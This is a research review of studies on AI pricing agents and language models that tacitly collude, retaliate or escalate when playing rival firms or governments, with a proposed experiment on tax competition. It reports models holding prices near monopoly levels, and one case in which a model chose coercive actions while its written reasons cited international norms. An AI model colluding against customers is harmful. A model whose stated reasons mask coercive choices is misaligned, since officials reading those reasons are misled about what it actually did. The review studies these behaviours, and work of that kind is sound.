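The best field evidence comes from Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. German petrol stations have to report their price changes, so the researchers had detailed price data, but they had to infer which stations used pricing software. They looked for sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to nearby rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifts happened at around the same time. Many of the shifts came in 2017, when the software became widely available.

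Stations might have adopted the software because their margins were already changing. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, since head offices often make such decisions.

Margins rose by 9% on average at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. If margins had risen only because the software was better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained as well. In local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted the software but didn't change when only one did.

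The increase was also gradual. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* estimates that it took a couple of years, about as long as other researchers had found for human collusion. At one price change an hour, a million periods of Q-learning would take 114 years, so the stations can't have trained algorithms like those of Calvano and colleagues from scratch on live prices.

It remains unclear what the software was doing. Xu notes that the study covers all kinds of automated pricing, including fixed rules that people wrote. The researchers also couldn't force a station to cut its price and watch how its rival reacted, as one can in a simulation. The slow rise is consistent with algorithms that gradually learned to retaliate, but also with managers who gradually learned which settings earned more. In the German data, a single adopter wasn't enough to raise margins, which counts against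 one of Xu's predictions, at least for petrol.

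## Do language models undercut their rivals or hold back?

Unlike a Q-learning algorithm, a language model could give a government a recommendation on the first day, with only instructions and some data. Its developer has already trained it on a huge amount of text, including a good deal about competition. It may therefore warn of a price war before anyone has cut a price, whereas a Q-learning algorithm has to undercut and lose money to learn that undercutting can start one. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that court cases and research papers on collusion, including their own, already influence how the models set prices.

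Language models also take their goals from instructions in ordinary language, which they have to interpret, whereas a Q-learning algorithm maximises a number its programmer chose. Small changes in the wording of those instructions can change prices substantially.

### One market, two sets of instructions

Fish and colleagues used the same market as Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Two copies of GPT-4 each set one firm's price in each of 300 rounds. Every round, each copy received its instructions, its cost, a price ceiling and a record of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits over the last 100 rounds. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each copy also wrote down plans and insights, which the researchers gave back to it in the next round. The copies could communicate only through their prices. The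 researchers didn't mention collusion or retaliation in the instructions, or tell either copy that its rival was a computer.

Both sets of instructions made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the model to explore many pricing strategies. The cautious set also told the model not to do anything that would "undermine profitability". The aggressive set allowed risky experiments and pointed out that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor.

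Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets of instructions. With the aggressive instructions, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. Each firm earned about 28.6 a round, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price, or about 55% on the profit scale from the previous section. With the cautious instructions, prices were higher still, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

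The aggressive instructions seem to have worked by drawing the model's attention to something it already knew. When the researchers asked whether charging less than a competitor usually sells more, models with either set of instructions answered yes 20 times out of 20. When one firm used the aggressive instructions and its rival used the other set, the firm with the aggressive instructions charged less and earned more.

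Changes in wording can also fail to have the effect that economic theory predicts. Fish and colleagues added to the aggressive instructions that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. This should have made restraint less attractive, but the average price stayed at 1.69. The models' plans became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, perhaps because any mention of the future draws attention to it.

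Firms might arrive at collusive instructions without meaning to, simply by keeping whichever wording earns the most. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic process repeatedly rewrote the models' instructions to increase profit. The models then kept prices up more steadily than with the original instructions, and the new instructions also worked in markets the process hadn't tuned them for.

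### Does the threat of a price war keep prices high?

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the plans the models had written. Of about 88,000 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's stated reasons may not be what drives its decisions, so the researchers tested whether changing the plans changed the prices. They went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set that round's price again. Over 3,024 tests, prices rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038.

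The researchers also erased the model's insights each time, which could have affected prices. But they did this in both tests, so it can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Concern about price wars therefore raises prices, though the effect of 0.039 is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

It is less clear that a price cut would have started a war, because the rival's responses look too weak to deter a firm from cutting its price. When one firm's price was 10 cents lower, the other firm's next price was only about 1 cent lower with the cautious instructions and about 0.2 cents lower with the aggressive ones.

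Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran a more direct test. They copied a market partway through a run, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compared its rival's next price in the copy and the original. Even a firm that cares only about current profit would cut its own price by 29–44% as much, so they counted a response as retaliation only if it was larger. Language models given only instructions, with no extra training, rarely retaliated, and only one in nine did so in the pricing game. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released in December 2025, did retaliate when given Fish and colleagues' set-up, and matched the cut almost exactly.

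Some of the other models charged high prices by default. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, priced well above the monopoly level. When Tran and Yu multiplied every money amount in the market by ten, which doesn't change the competition, the model priced almost exactly at the monopoly level. It seems to have chosen numbers that looked like reasonable prices, mostly without accounting for what its rival would do.

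They also trained small models by trial and error against different rivals. A model that faced a rival copying its last price learned to keep its own price at the monopoly level but never learned to retaliate. A model that faced a rival that kept undercutting it learned to match the cuts. Each model then played against a copy of itself. Both pairs could earn the same high profits, but only the pair trained against the undercutting rival would have punished a price cut, and only in four of nine training runs.

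Two AI advisers might recommend the same modest subsidy for different reasons, and the difference would matter to governments if a rival started offering more. An adviser that retaliates would leave that rival worse off for raising its offer, while one that holds back out of habit would let its own state lose one plant after another.

Newer models still charge high prices in this market. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the cautious instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, or about 43% on the profit scale. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes a small trial with GPT-6-Luna, a later OpenAI model. In three of five markets, both firms' prices settled in a range around the monopoly price within 23 rounds. In the other two, they stayed above it. When the researchers replaced one firm's model with a fresh copy, the copy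 started near the price ceiling in its instructions, and the arrangement broke down because prices rose rather than because competition returned.

### Bidding in an auction

Subsidy contests look more like auctions. In the auctions that Fish and colleagues ran with GPT-4 bidders, the seller received about 77% of the prize's value when a sentence in the bidders' instructions stressed lower payments, and nearly 99% when it stressed winning instead. If the prize were a factory worth $100 million, the firm would receive about $22 million more in subsidies with the second wording.

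Even the more restrained GPT-4 bidders gave up most of the prize's value in their bids, but Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning bidders did not when they learned only from their own results.

The two wordings resemble instructions a government might give. An economic development agency that wants to announce new jobs might tell its AI adviser to win projects, while a budget office might tell it not to overpay. If advisers respond as GPT-4 did, the agency's wording would lead to much larger offers than the budget office's, even though both would say they wanted what was best for the state.

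The experiment differs from a real contest in two important ways. The GPT-4 bidders each submitted one bid and learned the result afterwards, whereas a firm choosing a site can go back to a losing state and ask for more. Both bidders also valued the prize equally, which states rarely do.

### What the model sees

Bichler and colleagues studied a market in which two firms sell identical products and the cheaper one gets all the customers. This is like the factory contest, except that the lowest price wins instead of the highest offer. Most of the conventional learning algorithms they tested ended up setting prices near cost.

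Researchers compared two ways of deploying a language model as a seller. In one, the model set a single price every round and saw the full record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices. Two such sellers kept prices so high that customers received only 15% of the total gains from trade. In the other, the model acted only once every 25 or 50 rounds. It saw a summary of its own past profits and assigned probabilities to different prices, such as 60% to one and 40% to another. A program then used those probabilities to draw each round's price. With two of these sellers, prices gradually fell to the competitive level, and customers received 95% of the gains.

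The deployments differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with similar but not identical products. Having the model return probabilities made almost no difference, and prices stayed at about the monopoly level. Either hiding the rival's prices or replacing the full record with a summary cut the gap between actual and competitive prices roughly in half, and doing both lowered prices further. Under the full second deployment, prices were only 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Each variant had only five runs, and the results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of these effects is more reliable than their size.

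The models' notes suggest why information matters so much. With full records and visible prices, at least 96% of the notes discussed the rival, often in terms of avoiding price wars. With summaries and hidden prices, no more than 6% did, and the models followed a much simpler routine. They kept most of their previous probabilities, moved some weight towards prices that had recently made money, and seldom tried anything higher. If a high price found no buyers because the rival was cheaper, the model used it less often, so two sellers following this routine push each other's prices down.

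If this carries over to governments, AI advisers could more easily avoid undercutting rivals on tax rates, which are published, than on subsidy offers, which often stay secret until the deal is done.

### Anchor-and-harvest

Bichler and colleagues found a pattern they call anchor-and-harvest among sellers using different deployments, in which one seller holds a high price (the anchor) and another repeatedly sells just below it (the harvest). Prices in these markets don't simply settle halfway between the two results.

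In one run, one seller used full records to set single prices, and the other used summaries to return probabilities every round. Both could see each other's prices. After about 45 rounds of low and unstable prices, the first seller moved to the price ceiling of 0.36 and stayed there for all of the last 100 rounds. The second matched that price in about two-thirds of those rounds and otherwise charged one step less, which won it the whole market. Together they earned 98% of the monopoly profit, of which the second seller got 66%.

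In another run, the second seller couldn't see the first one's prices. It still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, but it couldn't set its price exactly one step below the first seller's. Prices rose and fell in cycles, as the first seller sometimes cut its price to win back customers and then raised it back to the top. The average price fell to 0.26, still more than twice the competitive level of about 0.11. Hiding a rival's prices had led two similar sellers towards competition, but here it only made high prices less stable.

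These were single runs, so they show what can happen but not how often. Which seller takes most of the profit also seems to vary. In a similar pairing with another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the two sellers split the profit equally. When the researchers turned on the model's reasoning mode, the seller with full records took 96%.

Among governments, the anchor might be a state that keeps its subsidies low while a neighbour regularly offers slightly more. Average subsidies would stay low, which would look like successful restraint, but the neighbour would get most of the plants.

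A language model's behaviour also depends on its rival. One of Bichler and colleagues' models played against a fixed rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it after a round without one. The model matched the rule's price from the third round, and because both made sales, the rule kept raising its price. Both reached the price ceiling by round 21. The same model did badly against a fast conventional learner that could see its prices. The learner stayed one or two steps below the model's high price and took 71% of the profit, and after about 200 rounds the model stopped setting high prices.

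### When rivals differ in patience, information or number

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested which differences between sellers matter. They used an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in the same market that Fish and colleagues used, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each condition. Two patient sellers, given a discount factor of 0.95 in their instructions, charged 1.80, 22% above the competitive price. Two sellers instructed to care only about the current round charged the competitive price, 1.47.

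When a patient seller faced an impatient one, prices were only 10% above the competitive level. The impatient seller kept its price a little below the patient one's, and the patient seller settled at about 1.65 to avoid being undercut further.

Unequal access to data had an even larger effect. When only one of two patient sellers could see its rival's past prices, the lift fell to 7%. The seller without this information stayed at about 1.60 and did not respond when its rival tried to raise prices, so the better-informed seller settled at 1.55.

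The theory of repeated games explains why the better-informed seller is the one that undercuts. Suppose a rival notices a breach only with probability m and retaliates permanently if it does. Keppo and colleagues show that restraint then requires

d ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + m(C − N)),

where D is the profit from breaking the truce for one round, C the profit per round from keeping it, and N the profit per round under competition. What matters is how well the other side can see, so a seller facing a poorly informed rival has little to fear. In the factory example, D is 89, C is 45 and N is 0. The lowest discount factor at which restraint lasts is 0.49 if the other state always notices a higher offer, 0.66 if it notices half the time and 0.80 if it notices a quarter of the time. A state that loses a plant can't tell from the loss alone whether its rival offered more or just won the coin toss.

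More competitors also made high prices harder to sustain, although less than the headline figures suggest. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they compare all of these with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Competition gets stronger as sellers are added, so the right benchmark is lower. Their own demand formula gives these prices:

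| Sellers | Competitive price | Price the models charged | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 2.10 |

Three sellers therefore charged the full monopoly price. Four charged about 23% above the competitive price, and five charged about 15% above it, measured by their lowest price in the final round. Restraint had clearly weakened among the five, who never settled on a common price, but it hadn't disappeared. Bichler and colleagues found a similar pattern in single runs. Four sellers with full records kept prices at the ceiling, while three-seller markets that mixed two deployments ended up close to the competitive level.

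A different kind of algorithm was more disruptive. When a language model faced a Q-learning algorithm that had finished training, prices were only 2% above the competitive level, and 8% if the Q-learner was still learning. The language model held its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learner kept jumping between prices. A difference in size between two models from the same family hardly mattered. A larger and a smaller DeepSeek model reached a lift of 21%, although they took more than twice as long, with the larger one mostly leading and the smaller one following. (What happens when rivals share the same model or vendor is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

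### Choosing quantities and sharing a prize

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and total output determines the price. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had GPT-4 choose both output and investment for a firm. GPT-4 settled on the Nash equilibrium quantity against a rival that always produced that quantity and against one that always chose its most profitable reply to the previous round. Against another copy of GPT-4, it sometimes produced only half that quantity, and average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the equilibrium price.

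They conclude that the models held back deliberately, since they chose investment almost perfectly and could find the equilibrium against other opponents. That evidence makes simple incompetence unlikely. But they didn't force one firm to raise its output and observe how the other responded, so we can't tell whether a threat of retaliation kept the firms holding back.

With five firms of different sizes, prices were 12–32% above the equilibrium. The four larger firms cut their output, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its equilibrium quantity and sometimes earned at least twice its equilibrium profit. It benefited from the others' restraint, much as a small country outside a tax truce does. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the two largest firms' models with programs that always chose the most profitable immediate reply, prices returned almost to the equilibrium,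 even though the other three firms used GPT-4.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies a contest in which bidders divide a prize in proportion to their bids. This is more like governments competing for mobile capital than for a single factory, because a higher bid wins a larger share rather than the whole prize. With two bidders and a prize worth 2, each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and has 0.5 left after paying its bid. If both bid 0.1, they still split the prize equally, but each has 0.9 left.

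Google's Gemini Pro bid the equilibrium amount when its instructions covered only the current round. It bid low when the instructions covered ten rounds and explained that both sides would gain by bidding less. Those instructions also recommended signalling with a low bid and punishing a rival who took advantage. The result is therefore evidence that the model can carry out a collusive plan, but not that it would come up with one.

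Yao and colleagues also ran a Cournot game in which two models gradually cut their output from 5 to 3.75, which maximised their joint profit. When the researchers made one firm raise its output to 5.625, the other went back up to 5, then returned to 3.75 once its rival had cut back sharply. But cooperation broke down as a known last round approached. One model raised its output slightly in round nine, then chose its most profitable immediate response in round ten. An AI adviser that knew a governor was about to leave office might behave similarly if its instructions covered only that governor's term.

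The models also failed to cooperate when they could see only the total output of several rivals, or when one firm valued the market much more than the other. Both conditions are common in fiscal competition.

### How much the model itself matters

GPT-4 competed or held back depending on its opponent, and a sentence in its instructions changed its prices, so knowing which model a seller uses is not enough to predict what it will charge. The choice of model still makes a large difference. Keppo and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs for each condition. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, or 57% above the competitive price, compared with 22% above it for the DeepSeek model. As before, the markup fell when the sellers differed, to 36% with differences in patience and 42% with differences in data. But all these prices were above even the monopoly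 price of 1.92, so the differences protected customers much less than they had with the DeepSeek model.

GPT-5-mini was also extremely sensitive to a direct instruction. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how, their average price fell to 1.04. That was 29% below the price ordinary competition would have produced and barely above their cost of 1, so they gave up nearly all their profit. Only the pair with unequal access to data priced near the competitive level. If a government told its AI adviser not to collude with other governments, the adviser might overreact in a similar way and recommend tax rates even lower than competition alone would produce.

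## What do AI agents do when they play rival governments?

A few researchers have had AI agents play governments that compete over capital, trade or territory. In most of these studies, the agent makes the decision itself, whereas an AI adviser would only recommend one to officials. Only one has governments compete over taxes.

### A tax game with mobile capital

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a group of regions, each with one government and 100 households. Each government sets taxes on income, assets and capital, and decides how much to spend. It tries to maximise the logarithm of output multiplied by equality, over up to 300 years. Equality here is one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. The governments learn by trial and error, using a version of PPO, the method that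 usually led to near-competitive prices in Deng and colleagues' markets.

Capital leaves regions that tax it more than average. Each year a region with K units of capital loses

φ × (its capital tax − the average capital tax) × K,

where φ measures how easily capital moves. Training starts with φ near 0 and raises it gradually to 1. A region that taxes capital one percentage point above the average then loses 1% of its capital a year.

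Guo and colleagues compared their own method with three standard ones. The governments ended up with these capital-tax actions:

| Learning method | Two governments | Five governments |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' method | 16.9% | 23.1% |
| IPPO | 16.0% | 20.5% |
| MAPPO | 19.5% | 21.6% |
| MAA2C | 20.2% | 20.0% |

With their own method, the action generally kept rising in the mid-sized settings and fell again with 50 governments. So the governments didn't race to zero, but that doesn't mean they colluded.

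The percentages are positions on the learners' own scale, so an action of 16.9% isn't a 16.9% tax. Guo and colleagues don't give the tax the governments would choose in a one-round Nash equilibrium, or the tax that would be best for all of them together. Without those two figures, we can't tell whether 23.1% reflects restraint, ordinary competition or a mistake.

The positive capital taxes are quite possibly a mistake. In the model's equations, income, asset and consumption taxes fund the government's budget, while the capital tax only affects where capital goes. Unlike the regions in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, a government therefore loses no revenue when it cuts its capital tax, and it gains capital that raises output. It would have little reason to tax capital at all, unless losing some made its households more equal. The governments may have set positive taxes simply because they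 hadn't finished learning.

The rise from two governments to five is also odd if the governments understood the competition. When one of two equal regions cuts its tax by a point, the average falls by half a point, so the region ends up 0.5 points below the average. With five regions, it ends up 0.8 points below, so the same cut attracts 60% more capital, which should make undercutting more tempting.

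A truce was possible in this game because each government sees what the others did last time and can change its policy every ten years, and the discount factor from one decision to the next is about 0.95. But nobody tested whether the others would retaliate if one government were forced to cut its tax. In the one run that Guo and colleagues plot year by year, the two governments' capital taxes followed different paths, which doesn't look much like a truce at a common rate.

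### A climate game with a benchmark

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) provides some of what the tax game lacks. Four identical countries decide every year how much to cut their emissions. Each pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with the other three, much as a region that keeps its capital tax high loses some capital to its neighbours. The countries also learn with PPO and can propose agreements to each other.

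The researchers first calculated that if all four countries followed a fixed policy of equal effort, each would score −21.78 with medium climate damage. (Scores are negative because they count only costs.) If one country then made less effort, its score improved to −21.69, while each of the others fell to −21.87. It gained 0.09 and the other three lost a total of 0.27, so this is the same kind of problem as in the factory contest.

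When agreements weren't binding, the learning countries' total score was between −89.50 and −88.15, worse than the −87.12 from equal effort. They did too little even though they could make promises every year. A small penalty for broken promises improved the total to between −85.86 and −85.10, although the countries still broke some promises. With a medium penalty, they stopped breaking them. With a large penalty, they avoided ambitious promises, and the total was as low as −88.53 in one of the three runs.

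Equal effort is an imperfect benchmark because countries did better when they faced a small penalty, so it understates what full cooperation can achieve. The test of reduced effort also used fixed policies, so it measures how tempting it is to cheat but not how a learning rival would respond.

Still, these agents failed to show mutual restraint when nothing enforced their promises. If tax-setting agents learned the same way, a non-binding compact between states might achieve very little.

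### Trade deals among six countries

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) tests whether the agreements that language models negotiate benefit the countries involved, which can't be judged from how often they reach one. Six simulated countries bargain once a year, for five years, over tariffs and over the share of their imports that each supplier gets. A program checks every signed deal, calculates how much trade takes place, and updates each country's economy. The final score combines growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and how far the country met its import and export targets.

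| Agent | Agreement rate | Economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model told to reason step by step | 75% | 57.1 |
| The same, with memory of earlier talks | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC, which also learns from results | 85% | 68.8 |

An agreement can fail to produce value in several ways. Two countries may agree on "market access" in terms too vague for the program to turn into a tariff or a share, so nothing changes. An exporter may also promise more than it can produce. If it can supply 100 units but has promised 80 to one country and 60 to another with equal priority, they receive about 57 and 43. Even a deal that is fully carried out may raise inflation or worsen the trade balance.

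Deals can also harm other countries. If a country promises one supplier 30% of its imports, its other suppliers must share the remaining 70%. This is similar to a fiscal externality. The deal would still count as a success in the agreement rate.

Kong and colleagues call the agreement rate a poor proxy for value. Their table only partly supports this. Both measures rank the five agents in the same order, but a larger gap in agreement doesn't always come with a larger gap in value. The plainly prompted model reached agreement 40 percentage points more often than the fixed rules and scored about 10 points higher. TACTIC scored nearly 12 points higher than that model while reaching agreement only 10 percentage points more often.

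In a separate test, TACTIC's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 repeated games. A version that couldn't carry lessons from one game to the next reached 65.2. The score covers only the countries an agent controls, so some of the improvement may have come at other countries' expense rather than from mutually useful deals.

All the language-model agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model. Kong and colleagues designed TACTIC for this game and warn that its advantage may not transfer to other games. The difference between reaching an agreement and gaining value from it should carry over more easily. Kansas and Missouri had an agreement, but Kansas still offered to pay 60% of the cost of a stadium to win a team from Missouri.

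### Which models would keep a truce?

Rival governments might well use models from different developers. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games. The models behaved much alike in auctions and other competitive games. They all scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness.

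AI models differed widely in how often they cooperated in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. Which company developed a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did.

The two extreme figures aren't fully comparable. The smaller models played against each other as well as against scripted strategies, while nine of the most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, faced only scripts and played each combination once. It is therefore more useful to look at how a model responded to what its rival had just done:

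| Model | Cooperates after rival cooperated | Cooperates after rival defected | Cooperates in the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both answer defection with defection, which tacit collusion requires. Gemini 3 Pro keeps cooperating until the information it has rules out punishment. GPT-5 Nano defects whatever its rival does, so a truce with it would fail immediately. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its rival defected (22.2%) than after its rival cooperated (14.3%).

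Even two models that retaliate reliably might not keep a truce for long. Suppose both start by cooperating and then follow Claude Opus 4.6's percentages. If each cooperates with probability x in one round, the probability in the next is

0.928x + 0.045(1 − x).

It falls to about 59% by the tenth round and eventually settles at about 38%, because every so often one of them defects, the other retaliates, and neither is very forgiving. The percentages are averages over many games and rivals, so a real pair might do better. But the calculation shows why a government might want an adviser that forgives an occasional defection.

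A government also couldn't assume that a newer version of its adviser would behave like the old one. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. If these tendencies carried over to tax advice, a routine software update could end a truce between two states without any official deciding to end it.

Affonso didn't test at scale whether telling a model to pursue a particular goal changes these tendencies. In the pricing experiments, a single sentence in the instructions changed prices a lot, so the instructions a state gives its model might matter more than which developer built it.

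### When the first attack ends the game

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave four models a much harsher choice. In each round, each player either attacks or does nothing. A player does best by attacking while the other does nothing, and worst by doing nothing while the other attacks. Both prefer peace to attacking each other, and the game ends after the first attack. Every model played 20 games against copies of itself in each of four conditions:

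| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players, known to last ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |

War broke out in 52 games of the basic version, and in 51 of them it began in the first round. Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in this version, so all 52 wars came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini.

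A third player makes war more likely even if nobody becomes more aggressive, because one more player might attack. The other three models went to war in 87% of two-player games. If each player decided independently, we'd expect about 95% with three players. The actual figure was 98%, so the extra player explains most of the increase. But it doesn't explain why Sonnet went from no wars to war in 30% of games, which suggests that Sonnet was less trusting when it faced two rivals instead of one.

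Messages helped, even though they weren't binding. In some games GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, which would remove the advantage of surprise. States could agree on something similar, such as a notice period before either offers a subsidy to a firm in the other state.

Governments in fiscal competition usually have more chances to respond than this game gives them. A state that loses a factory can bid more for the next one, but this game ends before anyone can retaliate. The results therefore provide little evidence about tacit collusion over ordinary factories. They apply better to a once-in-a-generation prize, such as a football team.

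### Deadlines and wording in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer contests in which each side could respond to the other. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, they could choose anything from complete surrender to full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give in.

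OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with deadlines. It was restrained and lost all four games without a deadline, but won six of the eight games with one. Its typical peak on Payne's escalation scale, which goes up to 1,000, rose from 175 (around nuclear posturing) to 900 (above a threat of strategic nuclear attack). It twice reached full nuclear war, but only because the simulation randomly made its chosen action more extreme. Games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't attribute the whole change to time pressure.

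Firms often give governments a deadline, and Kansas set one for its stadium offer. An adviser that had recommended restraint for years might therefore recommend a much larger bid on the last day. However, these games were about territory and survival and had a winner and a loser, whereas a state that loses a factory can still be better off than if it had overpaid.

One crisis experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), comes closer to advice because a model acts as the strategic adviser to one of two fictional countries. The model reads an account of nine rounds of escalation and recommends one action for the last round. The account is the same every time, and only the language of the instructions changes. According to a review, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese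 than in English. Two rival countries that asked the same model for advice in their own languages might therefore receive different recommendations. The review also cites evidence that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changes what models decide.

The way a dispute is described can also affect how often models escalate. In a simulated dispute over Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that the escalation rate of eight models rose from 10.7% to 28.6% when the instructions framed the dispute around coercion. In one game, a model playing the United States chose coercive actions but cited international norms in its written reasons. An official who read only those reasons could have thought the advice was more moderate than it was.

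### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have language models advise rival jurisdictions on taxes or subsidies. *LLM Economist* (2025) has a language model set income taxes for 100 simulated people, and *TaxAgent* (2025) tests a similar tax planner. Both simulate a single government, and *LLM Economist* leaves multi-country settings to future work. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) also leaves competition between regulatory agencies to future work.

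The experiment wouldn't be hard to run. It needs a game simple enough for researchers to calculate the competitive and the cooperative outcome in advance. Suppose two states tax the profits of firms that can move. If a state charges t% and its rival charges s%, the state's tax base is 120 − 4t + 2s billion dollars. A state that cares only about this round's revenue then does best to charge 15 + s/4, which gives these benchmarks:

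| Outcome | State's rate | Rival's rate | State's revenue | Rival's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-round Nash equilibrium | 20% | 20% | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Highest joint revenue | 30% | 30% | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| State undercuts its rival | 22.5% | 30% | $20.25 billion | $13.5 billion |

Each state would have an AI adviser that sees past rates and revenues and recommends the next rate. If the advisers settle at 28%, they are 80% of the way from competition to full restraint. If they settle below 20%, they are undercutting each other more than a government's self-interest would justify.

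High rates alone wouldn't show tacit collusion, so the researchers would also need a test like Tran and Yu's. After the rates settled, they could copy the game and cut one state's rate by four points for a single round. Even an adviser that maximized only current revenue would respond by recommending a one-point cut, so only a larger cut would count as retaliation.

Retaliation would also have to be strong enough to deter undercutting. The best possible undercut gains a state $2.25 billion, while each later round at the competitive rate costs it $2 billion. One round of retaliation is therefore too little, but two are enough if the discount factor is at least 0.67. To find out why an adviser did not undercut, researchers could replace its written plans partway through, as Fish and colleagues did with sellers.

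Subsidies need a separate game. One version could repeat the factory contest. Another could use the open, ascending auction that Slattery describes in Microeconomic Insights, with each plant worth different amounts to different states. Because the researchers would set those values, they could see whether an adviser stopped bidding below what the plant was worth to its state, which they can't tell from Slattery's real data.

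In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people playing city managers make a forecast, can receive advice from an AI system or a human expert, and then submit a final forecast. An experiment on tax rates could use the same steps. Some pairs of states would follow their AI advisers automatically, others would have people decide after reading the advice, and others would have people decide without AI. The last group is essential because an adviser that settles on a 25% rate raises taxes if unaided officials would have chosen 22%, but lowers them if they would have chosen 28%.

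I would vary the instructions first, since an adviser told to maximise revenue may behave differently from one told to bring in jobs or make residents better off. Next I would vary the number of states, whether they can see each other's offers, and whether they know which round is the last. I would also keep every number the same but tell the models that they are advising two firms on prices. This comparison would be easy to run and unusually informative, because any change in the recommendations would be due to the story alone.

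Each condition would need a fair number of runs. Sonnet's 20 games without a war don't establish firm restraint, because they are still compatible with a true war rate of up to about 14%.

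## How do governments use AI when they compete, and do officials follow its advice?

In most of those simulations, AI agents set policy themselves. Governments that compete for real firms seem to use AI mostly for earlier, more routine work, such as finding companies to approach and answering their questions.

### What investment agencies do with AI

The most detailed account is *Artificial intelligence for investment promotion* (2026), a report by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. It describes four ways that investment promotion agencies, the public bodies that try to attract firms to a country or region, use AI. Chatbots and similar systems answer investors' routine questions and guide them through licensing. Other tools search and summarise news, investors' queries and the agency's own files. Machine learning predicts which companies are likely to invest. Generative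 AI drafts proposals, marketing material and analytical notes, which staff still have to review.

Some agencies already use fairly ambitious tools. UNCTAD describes a tool in Estonia that monitors the media to judge investors' mood. Invest India scans news articles and earnings-call transcripts for possible investors, and Costa Rica's agency tracks more than 800,000 companies worldwide.

Most agencies in poorer countries have no such tools. Of the agencies that reported using AI, 82% were in high-income or upper-middle-income countries. UNCTAD checked 76 agencies in least developed countries and small island states and found chatbots or other visible AI tools at only ten. The tools cost only an estimated $300 to $6,000 a year, but many agencies lack the data and skilled staff to use them well.

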